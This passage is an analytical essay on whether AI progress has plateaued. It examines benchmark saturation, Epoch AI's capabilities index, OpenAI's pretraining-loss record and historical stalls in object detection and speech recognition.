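But a broader measure partly supports Marcus. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, using the kind of S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues proposed, so that no single test's ceiling limits it. On this index, GPT-4 scores 126.2, Claude 3 Opus 126.5 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo 127.6. The gain was 1.4 points in 13 months, compared with an average of about 6 points a year for the best models before reasoning training. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the true gain may have been larger, but Marcus still had good grounds for calling the past year slow.

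His inference about the future was weaker, because rivals can catch up with the leader whether or not the leader is still improving. Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, rates models much as chess players are rated. Stanford HAI reports that the top four companies' best models were about 97 rating points apart in its 2025 report and only 22 apart in March 2026. Yet scores on several of the hardest benchmarks rose by tens of points in 2025.

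The top Arena rating rose from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026. If Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, people would prefer the 2026 leader's answers to the 2023 leader's about 74% of the time, but to the fourth-placed 2026 model's only about 53% of the time. Companies can tune models to please Arena's voters, so part of the rise may not reflect better models.

### The reports of November 2024

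The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

Unlike Marcus, Sutskever was talking about one method of improving models, and he expected researchers to find something else to scale. Saturated benchmarks don't refute his claim. He explained it at the NeurIPS conference in December by saying that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

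OpenAI had already begun to scale a different approach with o1-preview, a reasoning model it released in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 129.4 for the GPT-4o version from three months earlier, so a much larger pretraining run had still produced a clear improvement. But o1, which OpenAI had released the previous December, scored 142.7. The reports were right that pretraining was no longer the quickest way to a better model.

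### GPT-5 and the reply from Anthropic

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. In the New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility that AI might not get much better than this. Many users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but GPT-5 seemed to them only somewhat better than the models they already had.

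On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0, almost 24 points more than GPT-4 but only 3 more than o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. At the best reasoning models' pace of about 14 points a year, the expected gain over that time was a little over 4 points, so GPT-5 was slightly below trend. Most of the progress since GPT-4 had already reached users in models with other names, such as o3.

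Epoch AI also compared the benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It had to use different benchmarks for the two periods, because by the time GPT-5 appeared, models had saturated most of the tests on which GPT-3 had scored meaningfully. It also favoured tests on which the older model in each pair had struggled. This choice guarantees plenty of room for improvement, so it suits a study of how large each step looked at the time but can't show whether the two steps were equally large.

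Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, disputed talk of a plateau on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5 came out. He said that people announced a slowdown about every six months and had always been wrong. Models were saturating new benchmarks within six to twelve months of release, he said, so the real constraint might be a lack of better tests. He also thought that more frequent releases made each step look smaller.

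Mann had an obvious interest in saying so, but the GPQA results support his claim about how quickly benchmarks were saturating. His remark about frequent releases explains the reaction to GPT-5 better than saturation does, since the disappointed users mostly judged the model by their own experience. Neither point rebuts Sutskever's argument, and Mann himself said that the field had needed to move from ordinary pretraining to reinforcement learning to keep progressing.

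### Harder tests over the same months

Stanford's AI Index followed the same shift from old tests to new ones. The 2024 edition listed ImageNet, SQuAD and SuperGLUE as saturated and pointed to harder replacements. The 2025 edition reported that in one year the best score on GPQA had risen 48.9 points, to 87.7%, and the best score on SWE-bench had risen 67.3 points, to 71.7%.

Both of those top scores came from o3, which OpenAI previewed in December 2024, a month after the reports about pretraining. Models without reasoning training had raised the record on GPQA Diamond from 38.8% at the end of 2023 to about 59% by June 2024, in the months around Marcus's essay. Reasoning models added almost 30 more points by the end of the year, with o1 reaching about 78% in September.

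By the 2026 edition, scores on GPQA had also reached or approached the human baseline. Accuracy on OSWorld, which has a system carry out tasks on a real computer, had risen from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. Stanford HAI also says that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Its chart gives scores as percentages of the human baseline, and the best model had solved about 81% of the problems.

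#### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions on subjects from classics to chemistry, each with a short answer that a program can check. The organisers tested every proposed question on leading models and kept only the ones the models got wrong.

The best models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam when the benchmark was released. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% without tools in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 44% in February 2026. Stanford HAI reports a gain of 30 percentage points in one year.

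Scores started low partly because of how the questions were selected, as with ImageNet-A, so the first few points gained are weak evidence of progress. The exam also contains faulty questions. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the reference answers in chemistry and biology, and a follow-up by the organisers put the figure at about 18%. If the higher estimate is right, the highest achievable score in those subjects may be near 70%.

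#### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the same week as the reports about Orion. It has several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The answers are numbers or other objects that a program can verify, and they are very hard to guess.

At first, no model solved more than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25%, but the version released in April 2025 solved only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with more computing power. It had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, which makes its early figure harder to interpret. Later gains were larger than the gap between the two results. GPT-5.2 solved 40% of the main problem set in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50%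 in March 2026.

Those problems have known answers. By September 2026, OpenAI's models were solving famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

#### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) designed the *Remote Labor Index* to test AI agents on paid work instead of exam questions. It gives them the client's brief and files from real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human evaluators then judge whether each agent's work is at least as good as what a professional delivered.

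In October 2025, when GPQA was close to saturated, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Marcus and other sceptics could fairly have cited that figure as evidence that systems with high exam scores could not necessarily do useful work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best systems still fail on most of the projects, but the top score rose almost 39 points in 13 months, which is incompatible with a plateau in this kind of work.

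### Pretraining loss

None of these tests isolates pretraining, because every score also depends on what the developer did to the model afterwards. Pretraining has a measure of its own, the loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Text reaches the model in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Over a text of N tokens,

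loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that predicted everything with certainty would have a loss of 0. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, gives OpenAI's record of this measure. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's code. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thinks better prediction is the main source of the intelligence that other training methods then harness. He wants companies to use the measure in shared safety limits.

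| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

The losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability, which is e raised to minus the loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%.

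Cotra and Denain, working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

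At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between the end of 2022 and February 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered it by about 0.08, so nearly all of the improvement in those three years had happened by March 2023. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, also reads the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

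Loss has a floor, much as accuracy has a ceiling, because no model can predict text perfectly. A loss can therefore also go flat because it is near that floor. But OpenAI's later models went well below the level at which the loss had been flat, so the flat stretch was stagnation.

### How far the record can be trusted

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, to one with about twice as many distinct tokens. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, the average token is harder to predict, and the loss per token can stay the same even if the model has improved. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test text is short. The blog's author thinks an artefact is possible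 but unlikely.

GPT-4.5, the former Orion, is an exception to the flat stretch in the chart. It had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. Making the model much larger therefore still lowered the loss in early 2025, while people were saying that pretraining no longer produced gains. OpenAI then went back to models with a higher loss and improved them in other ways, so part of the flat stretch probably reflects a choice of models that were cheaper to train and run.

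gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for what followed. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw argues, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from that month, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep fall is partly a catching-up and may not last. It would also mean that OpenAI's difficulties in 2024 were real but specific to one company, and no sign that the method was exhausted.

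Anthropic's record, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports the second half of that argument. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Google gave a similar account of its own models. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the project, attributed the model's improvement to better pretraining and better post-training (everything a developer does after pretraining), and saw no barrier to further progress in either.

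Raschka, a machine learning researcher, insisted throughout 2025 that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring". OpenAI's figures support that view for GPT-4.5 and for 2026, but they fit Sutskever's description better for the company's other models from 2023 to 2025.

### What reasoning training added

OpenAI's o3 shows how much a model could improve without better pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but a capability score of 149 instead of 127. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's table lists o3 at 147 and GPT-4o at 129. Even this smaller gap of 18 points equals about three years of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models.

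The loss could not have reflected this gain, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki also acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its perplexity. Anyone who had followed AI only through OpenAI's loss would have seen almost three years of stagnation while GPQA scores rose from under 40% to near the benchmark's ceiling.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The estimated date of the change is five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models may not fully explain it. Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation on each answer. Progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined.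 The exception was an index built from WeirdML, on which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these, which may be why progress there did not speed up.

The speed-up also came at different times for different companies. A recent entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page its pseudonymous author keeps adding to, splits the index by company and finds that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024, and that Anthropic did so in late 2025. Epoch AI's table shows the same pattern, with Anthropic's best score rising by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. The entry suggests that Anthropic's acceleration was the same one-off gain from reasoning training that OpenAI had seen earlier, whereas others credit AI agents that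 help develop new models.

Although OpenAI's loss has fallen, the best score on the index has so far risen hardly faster than before, at about 15 points a year from December 2025 to June 2026. Techkoll reports a tentative explanation from three METR researchers, who think that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length. In their explanation, benchmark scores depend on both this skill and the loss, and the balance between the two has changed from one OpenAI model to the next. Better use of tokens could have raised scores from 2023 to 2025 while the loss did not change, and the fall in the loss may account for part of the rise in 2026.

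## Telling a test's ceiling from a real stall

ImageNet, SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU were among the most heavily used benchmarks, so their history may not be typical. Two surveys of many more benchmarks found that flat records are common, but neither establishes how many were flat because the test had reached its ceiling. In at least two fields, object detection and speech recognition, the record stopped improving while large gains were still possible.

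### How often records go flat

Papers With Code was a website that collected benchmark results from research papers. Ott and colleagues used it to gather histories of record scores on vision and language benchmarks, keeping those with at least five records over at least a year. This gave them 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks are scored in more than one way. They then used a clustering program to group the histories by shape.

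| Shape of the record | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then flat | 378 | 35% |
| Flat, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

Of the 619 histories with a long flat stretch, 39% ended in a jump, and others may have jumped after the data ended. A long flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a record will stay where it is.

The grouping does not separate saturation from stagnation, because Ott and colleagues first rescaled each history to run from 0 at its lowest record to 1 at its highest. A benchmark stuck at 40% can therefore have the same curve as one stuck at 98%. The five-record minimum also excludes some of the worst stalls, such as a benchmark on which nobody beat the second record.

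Missing results can also make progress look stalled. Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code included only about a third of the papers with record-setting results for a sample of 20 datasets. The estimate is rough because it depends on just 14 record-setting papers in a sample of 365. If the missing records come from the middle of a benchmark's history, steady progress can look like a standstill followed by a jump.

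Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks and calculated a saturation index for each, which measures how close together the top models' scores are. They found high or very high saturation on 29, 14 of them very high. They favoured tests that appear in at least five developers' reports or in widely cited papers, so the proportion may differ among less popular tests. The 29 may include benchmarks on which the leading models are tied well below the ceiling.

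Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together and found that a benchmark's age and number of test items predicted saturation most consistently. Age alone was a weak predictor. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The effect of size is partly built into the index. If the first- and fifth-ranked models score 90% and 88%, the index is 0.98 on a test with 100 items but 0.82 on one with 10,000. Larger tests do distinguish models more reliably, but they would get a lower index even if each model's score were the same on tests of every size.

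Akhtar and colleagues found similar saturation on public and private benchmarks and concluded that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation on its own. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones, which is too few to rule out a useful effect. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

### Object detection before 2013

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (PASCAL VOC) challenge ran from 2005 to 2012. In its detection task, systems had to find objects from 20 everyday classes, such as bicycles, bottles and cats. The score was mean average precision, as in ImageNet's detection task, but on a scale of 0 to 100.

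Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that progress on the PASCAL VOC detection benchmark had been slow from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining existing systems or slightly changing successful ones. In *Object Detection in 20 Years*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2019) attribute the plateau to the limits of hand-designed features. The deformable part model, which won the challenge from 2007 to 2009, used such features to find an object's parts and then checked how they were arranged.

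Girshick and colleagues ended the plateau with R-CNN, a system based on a convolutional neural network. The table gives scores on the 2010 version of the test.

| System | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model, version 5 | 33.4 |
| UVA | 35.1 |
| Regionlets | 39.7 |
| SegDPM, the previous leader | 40.4 |
| R-CNN | 53.7 |

R-CNN first proposes about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object and resizes each to a fixed shape. A network with AlexNet's design turns each region into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a separate classifier for each class decides whether the region contains that object. Finally, the system adjusts the regions' positions.

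PASCAL VOC had too few labelled objects to train such a network from scratch, so Girshick and colleagues pretrained it on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs and then fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC. Fine-tuning added eight points. The UVA system proposed regions in the same way but described them with hand-designed features. R-CNN scored 15 points more than UVA even without adjusting the boxes at the end, so most of its advantage came from the network's features.

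The benchmark's ceiling cannot have caused the plateau. Zou and colleagues list scores of 33.7 for the deformable part model and 58.5 for R-CNN on the 2007 version of the test. Two faster successors to R-CNN reached 70.0 and 73.2 in 2015. Much higher scores were possible all along, but researchers lacked a method that could reach them.

A harder test would probably have shown the same stall. ImageNet's classification task had 50 times as many classes as PASCAL VOC, yet the 2012 runner-up, which still used hand-designed features, did no better than the 2011 winner. When neural networks ended the stall, scores rose on both old and new tests. R-CNN also led on ImageNet's 200-class detection test from 2013, scoring 31.4, against 24.3 for the next-best system.

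The breakthrough helped with some objects much more than others. Between SegDPM and R-CNN, the score for dogs rose from 40.4 to 70.0, but the score for bottles rose only from 35.5 to 35.9. Someone who followed only the bottle score would have thought the plateau was continuing.

### Speech recognition in the 2000s

Speech recognition was at a standstill for longer. In their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write that error rates fell throughout the 1990s, stopped falling in about 2000, and dropped suddenly when researchers introduced deep learning about a decade later.

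The usual measure is the word error rate,

error = (S + D + I) / N

where N is the number of words spoken, S the number that the system replaced with another word, D the number it left out and I the number it inserted.

Speech recognisers in the 2000s typically used a statistical method called a Gaussian mixture model to estimate which speech sound each short slice of audio contained. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu used a deep neural network for this step instead. The word error rate on recorded telephone conversations fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%.

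The older systems were far from the test's ceiling. In 2016 Microsoft researchers measured an error rate of about 6% for professional transcribers on similar calls. An older conventional system that processed the audio once, without adapting to the speaker, had an error rate of 27.4%. More elaborate systems did better, but they still made far more errors than people did.

In both fields, progress with the methods then in use had stalled. The stall ended when researchers adopted a different method, so observers would have been wrong to expect it to last.

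### Faulty items and illusory gains

Faulty test items can make a ceiling look like a stall, as OpenAI's inspection of SWE-bench Verified showed.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and test items that had leaked into training data. These 40 were more saturated than the other 20, but also older, with an average age of 52 months compared with 31. The faults may have caused the saturation, or researchers may have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks.

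Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see progress where there is none. Two 2019 reviews found this mistake in fields where papers regularly reported improvements.

The first, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* by Yang, Lu and colleagues, covered information retrieval, in which a system ranks documents by how well they match a query. The researchers collected published results on Robust04, a standard test based on news articles, and found no upward trend. The best results were about ten years old, and no recent neural network came close to them. New papers could still report gains because they compared their methods with weak older systems. When the researchers added five neural models to a strong older system, one improved it significantly.

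The second review, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* by Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences. The reviewers could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Carefully tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of those seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

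These errors came from unfair comparisons, so a harder benchmark would not have prevented them. If researchers tune a new method carefully and leave the old one at poor settings, the new method can win on any test. Rerunning the old method with equal care shows whether the gain is real.

### What a harder successor can show

People usually answer claims of a plateau by pointing to a newer test on which scores are rising quickly. But researchers build such tests from items that current models fail, which guarantees low starting scores and can produce part of the later rise.

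Some of the effect is chance. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the organisers keep only the questions it gets wrong. They keep about 700, and the model starts at 0%. If the same model takes the test again, it will score about 30% without having improved.

The effect is smaller in practice, because models fail many questions every time. Organisers can also correct for it by testing the model again on the final set and using the second score as the starting point. Even then, the comparison is unfair to the models used to select the questions, because a disproportionate number of the questions target their weaknesses.

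The other effect would remain even if chance played no part. Ho and colleagues' model, which the first section described in its simplest form, predicts a score of

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is larger if the items are all of similar difficulty. The next table shows what happens on three benchmarks when capability rises by half a unit.

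| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test, α = 1 | 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 |
| Successor, α = 1 | 30% | 41.4% | 11.4 |
| Successor with items of similar difficulty, α = 2 | 30% | 53.8% | 23.8 |

The improvement in capability is the same in all three rows, but the gain in points is up to 12 times as large on the new benchmark as on the old one. A steep rise on a new benchmark therefore does not show that progress is faster than when scores on the old one were rising two points a year.

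Rising scores on a new test can refute the claim that progress has stopped. Retesting a model that has not improved can raise its score by chance once, but it cannot keep raising it, and a steeper curve only magnifies real improvements. If scores keep rising for a year or two, and leaked answers and training aimed at the test do not explain the rise, then models are improving at those tasks. The new scores alone don't show whether they are improving more slowly than before.

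Running the same models on a saturated test and its harder successor helps distinguish a test's ceiling from a real stall, as the results for GLUE and SuperGLUE showed. The comparison is fairest when none of the models influenced the choice of tasks, which was true of the five sizes of T5 but not of BERT.

### Linking tests through shared models

Researchers can also combine many benchmarks into a single scale if some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 88% on an old test, while models B and C score 12% and 50% on a new one. If α is 1 for both tests, B is two units more capable than A, and C is two units more capable than B. C is therefore four units more capable than A, even though they have no test in common.

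Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that best fitted all the scores together. The program did not use the models' release dates, so the method did not force capability to rise over time.

The best models' capability nevertheless rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.67. For comparison, GPT-5 was about 0.56 units ahead of GPT-4.5. A search for a change in pace found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

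The size and date of this change are uncertain. Ho and colleagues ran the same search on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They tested only whether the search could detect an acceleration, so we don't know how well it can detect a stall.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same approach with newer data and different units. The table gives the best score in Epoch AI's list at each of four dates.

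| Date | Best model so far | Index | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – |
| End of 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

The index kept rising in 2024 and 2025, when prominent observers said progress was flattening. But it does show the slow year that Marcus pointed to in April 2024, so that year's flat MMLU scores probably reflected a real slowdown as well as the limits of the test.

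A stall of two to three months could easily go unnoticed. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or roughly three points either way, and at the recent pace of 14 points a year, three points is two to three months of progress.

The scale also can't be used to settle the older disputes, because Epoch AI has extended its data back only to December 2021 and advises caution with estimates from before 2023. The arguments over ImageNet took place in 2017 and 2018, and GLUE and SuperGLUE also saturated before the data begins.

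Combining tests leaves some of their faults in place. The formula assumes that a perfect system can score 100%, so if wrong reference answers cap a benchmark at 93%, the formula will understate the capability of models near that cap. Ho and colleagues also think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models had yet done well on them.

A single overall score can also hide a stall in one ability. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, but worse on GeoBench, which uses images. According to Epoch AI, progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can easily check the answers. Progress elsewhere may have been slower.

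### Measuring the length of tasks

A measure without a fixed maximum, such as METR's time horizon, avoids part of the problem. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. This time horizon can grow from minutes to hours, days or months, whereas a percentage score cannot rise above 100.

Ho and colleagues compared time horizons with their own capability scores and found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. On their fitted line, a gain of 0.55 units, the average for a year, makes the time horizon about 7.6 times as long, so it doubles roughly every four months.

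Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon also sped up in 2024, by 40% starting in October. The change was smaller and came later than the one in Epoch AI's own index. Since both measures sped up, a measurement error in one of them is a less likely explanation. They are not fully independent evidence, though, because both rely heavily on programming tasks.

The time horizon also has a practical limit. Once models can complete nearly all the longest tasks in the collection, researchers can no longer estimate how much further the models' abilities extend. The researchers then have to write longer tasks and find people to complete them, which becomes slow and expensive when a single task takes weeks.
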